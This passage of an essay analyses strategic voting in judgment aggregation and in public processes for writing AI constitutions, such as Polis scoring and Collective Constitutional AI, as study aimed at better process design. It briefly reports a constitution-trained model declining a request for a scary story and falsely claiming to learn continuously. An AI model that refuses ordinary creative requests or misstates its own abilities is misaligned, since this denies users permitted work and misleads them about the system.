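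Adding fake voters is less efficient than having real voters misreport their judgments. A supporter of b who votes against it reduces its margin by two, because b loses a yes and gains a no, while a fake voter only adds a no and reduces the margin by one. The margin for b is 340 votes, so blocking it takes 340 fake voters but only 170 misreports.

Fake participants can also overturn a vote that is safe from misreports. In a direct vote, c fails by 660 to 340, and its supporters can't change this by lying. But 321 fake voters could make c pass by 661 to 660. The remedy is to check who is voting, because a counting rule that treats all ballots alike can't separate fake ballots from real ones.

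But checking identities doesn't stop every kind of organized influence. In *Rules Before Oracles*, Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) simulate a poll in which authenticated participants read a selection of one another's arguments before voting. Coordinated groups flood the poll with arguments that all give the same reason. Under a simple way of weighting arguments, the share of the available reasons that a voter's selection covered dropped from 81% to 34%. When the weighting took the number of authors into account, the share dropped only to 44%. These groups change what other people see rather than misreport their own judgments, and the people they persuade vote sincerely.

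### What people do in experiments and elections

There is little direct evidence on how many people would vote against a premise they accept. Experiments on the doctrinal paradox have mostly asked which procedure people prefer, not whether they vote truthfully under it. For example, *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox* reports two experiments in which reframing the case reversed people's preference between voting on the elements and voting on the compound proposition.

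Experiments on other kinds of strategic voting have had mixed results. In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, Esponda and Vespa (2012) studied elections in which all voters want the correct decision but have to work out what the others' votes reveal. Between 50% and 80% of subjects failed to vote strategically, depending on the version of the experiment. Experience and hints about being pivotal didn't eliminate the mistake. Subjects mainly struggled to draw conclusions from imagined events, such as a tie among the other voters, and did better with events that had actually happened.

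Member 2 of the tenure committee needed that kind of reasoning when all three members wanted the right decision and each had her own evidence. An outcome-oriented voter voting on premises has a much easier task, because she only needs to notice that c depends on a and b, and then vote no on both. The failure rates in the experiment could therefore greatly overstate how many people would miss this.

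A complicated procedure doesn't necessarily make people honest either. In a laboratory experiment, Dellis and Kröger (2024) tested the argument that instant-runoff voting is too complex to exploit, so people will vote sincerely. Under this method, voters rank the candidates and the count repeatedly eliminates the weakest one. The complexity did make strategic voting harder, but people tended to fall back on a rule of thumb rather than vote sincerely. "Vote no on anything that could lead to c" is also a rule of thumb, and people could adopt it without any calculation.

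Using Japanese general election data, the economists Kei Kawai and Yasutora Watanabe estimated in 2013 that between 63% and 85% of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% of these strategic voters voted for a candidate other than their favorite. Both can be true because a strategic voter whose favorite has a real chance of winning has no reason to vote for anyone else.

The low figure is not very reassuring for votes on premises. In the example, all 660 opponents of c accept one of the premises, so following the recipe would require two thirds of the participants to vote against a premise they accept. The more relevant number may be the share who would lie if they had a reason to. If 63% to 85% of the 330 people who accept only b did so, there would be about 209 to 280 liars, well above the 170 needed. If the share were only 20% to 50%, the proportion who weren't making the mistake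 in Esponda and Vespa's experiment, there would be 66 to 165, just short even at the upper end. Neither study measured votes on premises, so these figures mainly show how uncertain any forecast is.

### Judges and the case of the coerced confession

The doctrinal paradox originally concerned courts with several judges, who publish their reasons. *Sincere and Strategic Voting Norms on Multimember Courts* argues that legal scholars have paid too little attention to how colleagues' views influence each judge's vote. Justice Anthony Kennedy's vote in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991) is a well-known example of such influence.

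Oreste Fulminante had been sentenced to death for murder after a trial in which the jury heard his confession to a fellow prisoner. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounts, Arizona's highest court held that the confession was coerced and ordered a new trial without it. The justices had to decide whether the confession was coerced, whether a conviction can ever survive the use of a coerced confession if the error was harmless, and whether the error was harmless in this case. The parts of the opinions that each justice joined, as listed by the U.S. Supreme Court, give this profile:

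| | Coerced? | Can such an error be harmless? | Harmless here? | New trial, on their own reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | yes | no | no | yes |
| Scalia | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | no | yes | yes | no |
| Souter | no | yes | no stated view | no |
| Kennedy | no | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes (5–4) | yes (5–4) | no (5–3) | no (5–4) |

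The majorities on the three issues required a new trial, but five of the nine justices, each following their own reasoning, would have let the conviction stand. Kennedy resolved the conflict by voting for the new trial. He explained that his view on coercion hadn't won a majority, and that he accepted the majority's holding to give the Arizona court a clear mandate in a death penalty case.

Whether Kennedy's vote was strategic depends on the definition. He didn't misreport any premise, since he openly said he thought the confession wasn't coerced. He also didn't manipulate the conclusion in Dietrich and List's sense, because his vote moved the court's decision away from his own conclusion. But he may have given up the result in this case to gain something he valued more. His vote let the court decide the case in line with its majorities on the issues, including the ruling he supported, that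 using a coerced confession can be harmless. Some would call the vote strategic in that broader sense.

Kennedy's vote is weak evidence that people lie about premises, because he gave up his conclusion to respect the group's judgment on a premise. That looks more like the behavior of a reason-oriented participant than that of member 3 on the tenure committee, who denies a premise she believes in order to get her conclusion.

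Such votes are also rare. In more than 150 earlier Supreme Court cases where a justice could have deferred to the majority on an issue in this way, only two justices did so, both in a single case from 1971. Justice White did it in 1989, shortly before Kennedy. But these counts include only justices who revealed the conflict between their reasoning and their vote. A judge who wanted a conviction to stand could falsely write that a confession was voluntary, and the opinion would still be consistent, so the published record can't show how often that happens.

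## What a participant must know and work out

Judges on the same court often know a good deal about one another's views, but a participant in a public vote on principles may know almost nothing about the other ballots. If the agenda is long, she may also struggle to work out which false ballot would help her. Either difficulty might lead people to vote honestly.

### Lying only when it is safe

In their 2019 paper, Terzopoulou and Endriss model a participant who has only partial information about the other votes. What she knows leaves a set of profiles that she considers possible. She misreports only if both of these conditions hold:

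- In at least one of these profiles, the false ballot leads to a result she likes better than the truthful one.
- In none of them does it lead to a result she likes less.

She is therefore extremely cautious. She doesn't weigh probabilities, so she tells the truth if lying would backfire in even one possible profile. She also tells the truth whenever lying would make no difference.

In the paper's example, Alice sits on the five-member tenure committee and opposes tenure. If she has discussed research and teaching with all her colleagues, but service with everyone except Enrique, she considers two profiles possible, which differ only in Enrique's view on service. With full information she would consider only the true profile possible, and with no information she would consider every profile possible.

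The more a participant knows about the others' judgments, the fewer ways a lie can go wrong. Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that if people with little information can exploit a rule, people with more information can exploit it too, so withholding information never makes a rule less safe.

### What Alice does when she can't see the votes

Alice thinks the candidate is excellent in research and service but not in teaching. Given how her colleagues vote, she can block tenure only by voting that the research is not excellent.

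If she cares only about tenure, she doesn't need to know those votes, because she can vote no on everything. Outcome-oriented participants can therefore manipulate premise-based voting even if they have no information.

Now suppose that tenure still matters most to her, but that between two results with the same decision on tenure, she prefers the one that matches her views on more of the premises. With full information, she would still lie about research. But suppose she doesn't know what her colleagues think about research, teaching or tenure:

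1. Lying can help her only by blocking tenure, and for that it must make a premise she accepts fail. Say she considers denying research.
2. Her vote on research might be pivotal. But for all she knows, every colleague rejects teaching.
3. In that case the candidate won't get tenure whatever she does. Her lie would still change the committee's verdict on research from yes to no, so the official record would be further from her views and she would have gained nothing.
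4. The lie could leave her worse off, so she votes honestly.

A lie does harm when it changes the verdict on a premise but not the decision on tenure. The argument needs two hidden premises because if she lies about one, the other must be uncertain. If research were the only hidden premise and she knew that the others would pass, any lie that defeated research would also block tenure.

The views on tenure must also be hidden, although Terzopoulou and Endriss's formal statement hides only the judgments on the two premises. Suppose the votes on research and service are hidden, but Alice knows that Bob and Carol want the candidate to get tenure. Bob and Carol must therefore accept all three premises. With Alice's own honest votes, research and service each get at least three votes, and she already knows that teaching has three, so the candidate would certainly get tenure if she voted honestly.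 If she rejects research instead, she blocks tenure when Deniz and Enrique also reject it and changes nothing otherwise, so the lie is again safe. This is a practical weakness, since people often know which side their colleagues are on without knowing their reasons.

If Alice gives every proposition equal weight, a lie never gains her more matches than it costs, so she votes honestly whatever she knows. The results for premise-based voting with one conclusion are:

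| What participants care about | Everyone knows all the votes | Votes on two premises and the conclusion are hidden | Nobody knows anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the conclusion | manipulable | manipulable | manipulable |
| The conclusion first, with the premises as a tie-breaker | manipulable | strategy-proof | strategy-proof |
| All propositions equally | strategy-proof | strategy-proof | strategy-proof |

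### How much protection the middle row gives

Terzopoulou and Endriss describe the information that an organizer has to withhold as negligible. They measure uncertainty roughly as the share of all profiles that a participant still considers possible. With $k$ premises and $n$ participants, hiding two premises leaves a share of about

$$\frac{4^{\,n-1}}{2^{\,k(n-1)}} = 2^{-(k-2)(n-1)}.$$

For a committee of five, this is about 6% with three premises and 1 in 4 billion with ten. But the AI assistant example has only two premises, so hiding two means hiding everything. Even on a long agenda, the organizer must keep everyone's views on two questions secret, which is harder than it looks from the tiny percentage.

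The result also depends on Alice's caution. Suppose instead that she weighs probabilities. Let $V$ be the value to her of blocking tenure, $w$ the value of a correct record on research, and $s$ the chance that the other two premises pass. Her lie matters only if her vote on research is pivotal. In that case it costs her $w$ for certain and gains her $V$ with probability $s$, so she should lie if

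$$sV > w.$$

If tenure matters ten times as much to her as the record, she should lie whenever $s$ is above 10%. If she puts tenure first, and would give up any improvement in the record for even a small chance of blocking it, she should lie whenever $s$ is above zero. The chance that she is pivotal on research does not affect the comparison unless lying itself bothers her.

In the example of the AI assistant, $s$ could be close to 1. Someone who accepts only a might consider voting against it. Her lie would be pointless if b failed, but she has little reason to worry about that if a poll has shown that 67% of participants accept b.

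### Rules that are safe when nobody knows anything

The plurality rule, which selects the judgment set that the most people submit, can be manipulated when people know how the others will vote. But Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that when there are at least seven participants and they know nothing about each other's votes, nobody who prefers outcomes closer to their own judgments will risk switching to a false ballot.

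The reason is that a participant who switches might give up a winning position. Suppose seven people vote. Three of them, including her, submit her true judgment set, three submit the set she wants to defeat, and one submits the set she might switch to. If ties go to her true set, it wins. If she switches, the set she wants to defeat wins with three votes, against two for each of the others.

This rule is complete, consistent and responsive, and it has no dictator. Dietrich and List's dictatorship theorem therefore doesn't extend to participants who know nothing about each other's votes.

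A participant can manipulate some rules, though, even without knowing how the others will vote. The *average-voter rule* selects the submitted judgment set with the smallest average distance to all the ballots. Terzopoulou and Endriss give an example with three participants, one of whom dreads a single result and doesn't mind any other. She can safely submit the exact opposite of that result, however the others vote.

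### Anticipating other people's lies

All of these participants assume that everyone else votes honestly. *Strategic manipulation in judgment aggregation under higher-level reasoning* (Terzopoulou and Endriss, 2021) drops that assumption. A participant at level 1 expects the others to vote honestly, a participant at level 2 expects them to reason at level 1, and so on.

In one example, the leader and the deputy of a political party vote on whether to create a secretary position. To avoid fights over whom to hire, the party creates the position only if exactly one of them votes for it. The leader wants the position and the deputy doesn't, and each knows what the other wants.

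| Both reason at | Leader votes | Deputy votes | New position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (honest) | yes | no | yes |
| Level 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Level 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Level 3 | no | no | no |
| Level 4 | yes | no | yes |

At level 1, the deputy expects an honest yes from the leader and cancels it by also voting yes. At level 2, the leader expects this and votes no. At level 3, the deputy expects the leader's no and can go back to voting honestly. At level 4, the leader expects the deputy to be honest and votes honestly too. Both are now voting honestly, so the cycle starts again at level 5.

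Every rule falls into one of three categories, given what participants know and what kind of preferences they have:

- *Strategy-proof at every level.* If nobody has a reason to lie at level 1, people at level 2 expect honesty and so face the same choice as at level 1. The same holds at all higher levels. Majority voting on each proposition belongs here for closeness-respecting preferences.
- *Manipulable at every level.* Suppose that the leader doesn't know whether the deputy cares about the result. She can never be sure that lying is safe, so she always votes honestly. The deputy can count on this and gains by lying at every level.
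- *Strategy-proof only at every $k$th level, for some $k$ greater than 1.* When both know what the other wants, the party's rule is safe at levels 4, 8, 12 and so on.

The party's rule can belong to any of the three categories. If the leader and the deputy know nothing about each other's views, neither will risk lying, and the rule is safe at every level.

A rule that people can exploit at level 1 is never safe at two levels in a row. If participants at one level have no reason to lie, those at the next level expect truthful opinions, just as at level 1, and can exploit the rule again. An organizer therefore can't rely on participants being too sophisticated to lie. Terzopoulou and Endriss cite evidence that people rarely reason beyond three levels, and the members of a group are unlikely to all stop at the same level. Designers of software agents, however, could fix the level in advance.

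Reasoning about other people's lies can also backfire. In the original three-member tenure committee, members 2 and 3 both oppose tenure, and either could block it by denying a premise. Suppose that everyone knows this. At level 1, both lie. At level 2, each expects the other to lie, so she votes honestly. The candidate then gets tenure although both oppose it. This happens only because people in the model prefer honesty when a lie seems unnecessary. Someone without that preference could vote no on everything at any level.

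With plurality over whole judgment sets, the second level of reasoning can lead participants back to honest voting. Suppose the participants in the example know only that accepting all three propositions is the most popular judgment set. Someone who accepts only b might switch to accepting only a to defeat that set. At level 2 she realizes that people who accept only a might be switching to accepting only b. Her honest ballot might then make her own judgment set win, so switching is no longer safe.

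### How hard it is to find a profitable lie

Knowing the others' votes is of little use to a participant who can't work out how to vote in response. That is easy when the only conclusion requires all the premises, since anyone who rejects the conclusion can vote no on every premise.

A longer agenda can be much harder to manipulate. Suppose a company has participants vote on 40 principles and derives dozens of behaviors from them. Some behaviors follow only if a certain principle fails, so a no vote that blocks one unwanted behavior may allow another. A participant can answer yes or no to 40 principles in $2^{40}$ ways, or about a trillion, and each additional principle doubles that number.

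Endriss and colleagues prove that it is *NP-complete* to decide whether a participant in premise-based voting can gain by misreporting, when she knows all the other votes and gives every proposition equal weight. *NP* is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check. Here the solution is a false ballot, and checking it only requires recounting the premises, deriving the conclusions and comparing the result with her views. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. A method that always solved it quickly would also quickly solve many hard problems in scheduling and route planning, and nobody knows such a method.

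Some other rules make manipulation even harder. Conati, Niskanen and colleagues, in *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Manipulation and Bribery in Judgment Aggregation*, study five rules, which the field mostly names after people who proposed similar methods for elections:

- Kemeny is the distance-minimizing rule.
- MaxHamming is the rule that protects the worst-off participant.
- Slater selects the consistent judgment set that agrees with the majority on the most propositions.
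- Young ignores as few ballots as possible until the remaining majorities are consistent.
- Dodgson changes as few individual judgments as possible until the majorities are consistent.

For all five, the manipulation problem is complete for the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of complexity classes with NP on the first level. At the second level, even checking a proposed solution is hard. The participant needs a false ballot such that every result the rule might then select contains what she wants. A machine that could instantly solve any NP problem could check one ballot for her, but she would still have to find the right one among an enormous number. The problem remains this hard even if she cares about only one proposition.

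The same complexity also burdens the organizers, who have to work out the result. This is easy under premise-based voting, but Endriss and colleagues show that it is intractable in general for the distance-minimizing rule.

### What a solver can do with real data

These are worst-case results. No known method is fast on every possible set of ballots, but most real votes may be much easier. Conati and colleagues tested this with a program that repeatedly proposes a false ballot and looks for an outcome that would make the ballot fail. When it finds one, it rules out that ballot and others that would fail for the same reason.

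The program was run for up to 30 minutes on each of 405 cases based on PrefLib, a collection of datasets in which people rank options. In each case, the first voter in the data tried to get their favorite option to the top of every result that the rule might select.

| Rule | Cases solved (of 405) | Voter can succeed | Voter can't succeed | Successes found by a simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
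| Kemeny | 89 | 61 | 28 | 58 |
| Slater | 169 | 66 | 103 | 50 |
| MaxHamming | 44 | 29 | 15 | 25 |
| Young | 241 | 40 | 201 | 40 |
| Dodgson | 55 | 45 | 10 | 43 |

The program solved between 11% and 60% of the cases, depending on the rule. The last column suggests that complexity offers less protection than these percentages might indicate. The simpler version of the program, which rules out only one false ballot at a time, still found 216 of the 241 successes. The improved version was mainly better at proving that a voter could *not* succeed, which requires ruling out every ballot. A would-be manipulator doesn't need such a proof, because she can vote honestly if she hasn't found a useful lie after half an hour.

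A case counts as a success if any ballot gets the voter what they want, so the successes may include cases in which an honest ballot would have worked too. The table therefore shows that the search for a winning ballot often ends quickly, but not how often lying helped.

In the literature on elections, *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009) reports growing concern that worst-case results may not reflect how difficult manipulation is in practice, and mentions several theoretical results suggesting that it is often easy. One reason for caution is that real votes are correlated, while worst-case proofs can use any combination of ballots, even artificial ones. Endriss and colleagues likewise warn against treating results like their own as a guarantee of protection.

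A participant also doesn't need the best possible lie. On the agenda with 40 principles, she may care about only two or three behaviors that have been in the news. She can then consider only the few principles behind them, at the risk of losing something she hadn't thought about.

### Asking an AI for help

A participant who finds the calculation too hard could ask an AI model to do it. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for measuring how well language models find profitable misreports. It has 600 elections with five voters and three to five candidates, under five voting rules. In exactly half of them, the model's voter can gain by misreporting.

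The model receives its voter's true ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order, and must then submit a ballot. One version of the instructions tells it to vote according to the true ranking, and another tells it to get the best winner it can. A third version reminds it that honest voting is important, and a fourth casts it as an expert in voting theory. In each case, a separate program tries every possible ballot to check whether a dishonest ballot would get the voter a better winner than an honest one, and whether the model found such a ballot.

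The paper sets out a plan for collecting 9,600 responses from four models but contains no scores for any model. It gives results only for three simple strategies:

| Strategy | Finds a profitable lie when there is one | Misreports when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Always vote honestly | 0% | 0% |
| Submit a random valid ballot | 22% | 93% |
| Try every ballot | 100% | 0% |

A model that scored around 22% on the first measure would therefore do no better than chance. The second measure separates models that can find an advantageous lie from those that lie indiscriminately.

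The last row may matter more than any model's score, because with five candidates there are at most 120 ballots to try, and a short program can check them all. A participant's model doesn't need to reason out which untruthful ballot to cast if it can write and run that program. For longer agendas, Conati and colleagues have published their solver as open-source software. Complexity is therefore weak protection against anyone with access to a capable AI model, at least on agendas short enough for the public to vote on.

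But models don't necessarily misreport on their own initiative. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had language models act for people in matching markets, where a central procedure assigns people to places such as schools or jobs based on the rankings they submit. Under two common procedures, the models reported their preferences truthfully much more often than human subjects did in comparable experiments. But they weren't always more honest under a strategy-proof procedure than under one that isn't, so their honesty doesn't seem to come from working out the incentives. They might still misreport if a user asked directly how to stop the assistant from writing one-sided political text.

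AI advice could also make it easier for a group to act together. According to Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, people increasingly ask chatbots how to vote. In an experiment during Japan's Lower House election in February 2026, five models all recommended the Japanese Communist Party when given left-leaning positions. If people with similar views get the same advice, they can vote alike without having agreed to. In the AI assistant example, the 170 people needed to block c by denying b wouldn't have to find each other. It would be enough for just over half of the 330 people who accept only b to ask a chatbot how to stop c and follow its advice to vote no on everything.

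An AI model can't see the other ballots, though it could estimate the votes from polls. It also may not know how a principle would change the trained assistant.

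## Checking public input processes for AI constitutions

When members of the public vote on principles for an AI model, the behavior they care about depends on a training process that nobody can fully predict. This changes how much a voter can gain by misreporting their views. It also means that anyone checking a public input process has to examine every step from recruitment to training, because the vote count is only one of the steps that shape the result.

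### How Collective Constitutional AI worked

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, ran the best-documented vote of this kind in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that they recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company to match the population in age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted more spam.

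The participants used a modified version of Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. According to the instructions, the researchers would use the rules to directly instruct a chatbot. The participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, and submitted 1,127 statements. The paper gives an average of 34 votes per person, but that is the number of votes per submitted statement. The organizers had written 21 statements to start with, including one that asked the AI to be careful about balancing both sides on controversial political issues.

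The organizers then did a good deal of work by hand:

- They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything that training on principles couldn't achieve, such as keeping the AI up to date with current events. This left 275 statements.
- They ranked the statements by a score that rewards agreement across different groups of voters, and went down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas. They chose this number because the constitution Anthropic was already using for its Claude models contained 95 ideas.
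- They merged overlapping statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished Public constitution has 75 principles.
- They trained one model on the Public constitution and another on Anthropic's existing one, called the Standard constitution, and kept everything else the same.

*Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the Public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. The two models were about equally good at mathematics and language tasks, and people found them about equally helpful.

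### Training as an unknown connection rule

In this process, the statements on Polis were the premises and the trained model's behaviors were the conclusions. Nobody voted on the behaviors, so this was a form of premise-based voting. The connection rule was the training. An AI model repeatedly judged which of two answers fit a principle better, and the trained model learned from those judgments.

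Members of the tenure committee can read the connection rule in the university's regulations, but participants on Polis had to guess how the principles would affect the model's answers, and some of the effects would have been hard to foresee. One of the 75 principles is to choose the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the Public model declined to write one, while the Standard model began a story about a girl alone at home. Another principle is to choose responses that indicate learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model claimed to learn continuously. Some people who voted for these ideas may not have wanted these results, because they enjoyed horror stories or wanted an assistant that is accurate about its own abilities.

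Two of the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out differences between the models, so these answers show how the models can differ but not how often they do. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

Developers can't compute the connection rule either. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists several ways models can depart from the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. Training can accidentally teach behavior that contradicts the text, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

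To see what this does to the incentive to lie, take a participant who accepts a principle but dislikes one behavior that it might encourage. Let $r_1$ be the chance, in her opinion, that the model will show this behavior if the principle gets in, and $r_0$ the chance if it doesn't. Let $V$ be the value to her of preventing the behavior and $w$ the value of having the principle in the constitution. If her vote decides whether the principle gets in, she gains by lying only if

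$$(r_1 - r_0)V > w.$$

Under the rule "c if and only if a and b", when b is certain to pass, $r_1$ is 1 and $r_0$ is 0, so she should lie whenever she cares more about the behavior than about the principle. If she instead thinks the principle would raise the chance of the behavior from 25% to 30%, she should lie only if she cares more than 20 times as much about the behavior as about the principle.

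She may not even know whether $r_1$ is larger than $r_0$. The Public constitution puts much more weight on objectivity than the Standard one. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained at length why it was real, and the Standard model refused to answer. But the Public model seems to have refused more often on survey questions about political opinions. Someone who wanted a less evasive assistant could therefore have argued for voting either way on the objectivity principles. The extremely cautious participant that Terzopoulou and Endriss describe, who lies only if it can't backfire, would vote honestly here.

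The link between a principle and a behavior is probably tighter for narrow principles. *C3AI* reports an earlier finding that a few general principles about the good of humanity are enough to make a model relatively harmless, while specific principles help steer finer details of its behavior. But a narrow principle often comes close to naming the behavior, so someone who opposes one-sided political writing has no reason to lie about the statement "The AI should not write one-sided political text", and on Polis she could have submitted it herself. The riskiest principles are therefore likely to be those in between, which are general enough for people to like in the abstract but specific enough for them to foresee a consequence they don't want.

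I would not expect uncertainty to protect such votes indefinitely.

 

People can act on a guess about training even if the guess is wrong. Organizers may also reduce the uncertainty. *Collective Constitutional AI* suggests showing participants examples of model behavior so they can connect abstract principles to results. This would help sincere voters understand what they are choosing, but it would also help strategic voters see which principles to attack.

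Training may also follow the text more closely than it did in 2023. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) cites an Anthropic report that training on its constitution improved the model's alignment and that the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI now publishes tests of how well its models comply with each part of the Model Spec. As the effect of a principle becomes more predictable, the vote becomes more like the tenure committee's.

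### How Polis scores a statement

Besides counting the votes for each statement, Polis places every participant on a two-dimensional map based on their votes on all the statements, so that people who vote alike end up close together. It then divides the map into opinion groups. Collective Constitutional AI reports two groups, with 708 and 386 members, although this adds up to more than the 1,002 people recruited.

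The score of a statement $s$ is the product of its support in each group $g$:

$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

Here $P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$ is the estimated probability that a random member of group $g$ agrees with statement $s$. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, explains that even one small group can keep a statement's score low if its members are united against it. This is meant to stop a large group from simply getting its way.

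The same number of votes can therefore lead to very different scores. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 participants agree with a statement and 400 disagree:

| Size of the two groups | Yes votes in each | Support in each | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 300 and 300 | 60% and 60% | 0.36 |
| 500 and 500 | 450 and 150 | 90% and 30% | 0.27 |
| 500 and 500 | 500 and 100 | 100% and 20% | 0.20 |
| 600 and 400 | 600 and 0 | 100% and 0% | near 0 |

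The last score isn't exactly 0 because Polis adds a few imaginary votes to each group to smooth the estimates. If it adds one yes and one no to each, the score is about 0.0025.

The same 600 people could support the statement in all of these cases. Its score changes because participants' votes on *other* statements put them in different groups, so the rule violates independence.

The limit of 95 ideas also violates independence, even if the groups stay fixed. Suppose two statements are competing for the last place, and a participant agrees with both but cares more about the one slightly behind. She can get her favorite in by voting against the other, even though the same people support her favorite as before.

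Dietrich and List's Theorem 1 implies that a rule that isn't independent is manipulable. The theorem assumes that everyone judges every proposition, so it strictly applies only to a version of the process in which all participants vote agree or disagree on every statement. It doesn't establish how often a participant would have an opportunity to misreport, whether she could recognize it, or how much she would gain.

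### What a misreport could achieve on Polis

The lowest score that got a statement into the Public constitution was about 0.723. Treat this as a fixed cut-off, and let two groups have $n_1$ and $n_2$ members, of whom $y_1$ and $y_2$ agree with a statement. Leaving out the imaginary votes, the score is

$$\frac{y_1 y_2}{n_1 n_2}.$$

Now suppose a participant in the larger group disagrees with the statement. If she misreports her views on other statements so that Polis puts her in the smaller group, and nobody else moves, the top of the fraction stays the same. The bottom becomes

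$$(n_1 - 1)(n_2 + 1) = n_1 n_2 + (n_1 - n_2 - 1),$$

which is larger than before as long as the first group had at least two more members than the second. The score therefore falls.

For example, suppose the groups have 700 and 300 members, of whom 596 and 255 agree with a statement. The score is 151,980 / 210,000 ≈ 0.7237, so the statement is included. If one person who doesn't agree moves from the larger group to the smaller one, without changing her vote on the statement, the score falls to 151,980 / 210,399 ≈ 0.7223 and the statement is excluded.

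This works only because the statement was almost exactly at the cut-off. She would also need to know where the boundary between the groups was, and her false votes could affect the statements she lied about. A plain "disagree" avoids these problems and usually has a much larger effect, so changing groups is mostly a theoretical possibility for an individual.

Strategic voting could be more useful to an organized bloc. Suppose that 960 of 1,000 participants agree with a statement and the 40 opponents are spread evenly over two groups of 500. Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates gives a score of 0.96 × 0.96 ≈ 0.92. If the 40 opponents vote alike on dozens of other statements, against the majority, Polis might put them in a group of their own. The statement would then have 100% support in the other groups and none in theirs, and its score would drop to nearly 0, so a rule meant to protect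 minorities would give 40 people a veto. Whether this would happen depends on how the method draws the groups. In a process with only two large groups, the bloc might be absorbed into one of them.

A high cut-off also lets fewer ordinary misreports defeat a statement. With two equally supportive groups, a statement needs about 85% support in each, since 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.723. A statement with 450 supporters in each of two groups of 500 scores 0.81, but if 49 supporters in one group vote against it, its score falls to 0.9 × 0.802 ≈ 0.722. Under a simple majority vote, defeating the same statement would take 400 misreports.

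In the real vote, even fewer people might have been enough, because most participants saw only a fraction of the statements. If all the votes had gone to the 275 statements that survived moderation, each would have received about 139 votes. In the group proportions that the paper lists, about 49 of those would come from the smaller group. One vote from that group would change the score of a statement near the cut-off by about 0.017. The median score of all statements was 0.70, so many may have been one or two votes from a different result.

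Still, several features of the process would have made it hard to exploit:

- *Recruitment.* The participants were strangers whom a survey company had selected, so they had little chance to coordinate. An open consultation, in which anyone can share the link, would be more exposed.
- *Limited views of the ballot.* A participant who voted on 38 statements saw about 14% of those that survived. If the statements came up at random, she would probably never have seen the one she wanted to defeat, unless she went on voting for a long time.
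- *Repetition.* The researchers' list of overlapping statements includes ten about objectivity or lack of bias, which they merged into four. Someone who wanted to keep this idea out would have had to defeat all of them.

Information about the opinion groups would help a manipulator. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) describes a live display of these groups as part of the usual interface, so participants can see them while they are still voting.

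The cut-off would also have affected the constructed vote on the AI assistant. Suppose the groups are divided by other issues, so that each has the same mix of views on political writing. Premises a and b, with 67% support each, would score 0.45. The statement "The AI should not write one-sided political text" would have 66% support and score 0.44. All three would be left out, so opponents of c would have no need to lie about a. But the constitution would then contain nothing on the matter, and other principles and the training process would determine what the AI does.

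Two real statements similarly lacked enough support across the groups. One asked the AI to put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other asked it to put individual liberty above collective welfare. Keeping only principles with broad agreement avoids some strategic fights, but it does so by leaving disputed questions to the developer and the model.

### Judging answers instead of principles

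In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), by contrast, about 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts each. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. OpenAI then looked for places where the participants' views differed from the Model Spec.

A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt.

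Here people judged the conclusions, and the company inferred the premises from those judgments. This removes the incentive to misreport in the tenure example. Someone who doesn't want the assistant to write one-sided political text can honestly rank such an answer last without having to deny a principle she believes in.

She could still gain by exaggerating, because the company generalizes from particular answers. Suppose she thinks the assistant may write a one-sided speech for a school debate but not for an election campaign. If she expects the company to derive one rule for both, she might rank the school speech last as well. Her stated reasons could matter too. In one method OpenAI tried, a researcher proposed changes and an AI model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. A participant could offer a reason that sounds more persuasive than her real one.

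Dietrich and List's test can't settle how vulnerable this process is to strategic voting, because the process had no fixed rule for turning rankings into a new Model Spec. The reviewers also considered safety policy, practical constraints and risks the participants hadn't seen, such as mass manipulation. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondhand summary by a seller of AI services, reports that OpenAI kept its restrictions on tailored political content although many participants wanted to relax them.

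This discretion makes misreporting less rewarding, since even a successful lie may be discarded in the review, but honest answers may be discarded too. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with the participants, so they had no chance to object if the company had misunderstood them. It did publish the data, so outsiders can examine at least the first step.

### When a language model writes the statements

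In a third kind of process, participants describe their opinions in their own words and a language model writes the statements. In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) develop a method that produces a short list of statements representing the participants in proportion to their numbers. An earlier pilot by Fish and others, with hundreds of participants, produced five statements about how much chatbots should adapt to individual users.

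In a simplified version with 1,000 participants and five statements of equal length, each statement should represent 200 people. The method works like this:

1. The language model writes a statement that as many people as possible will strongly support.
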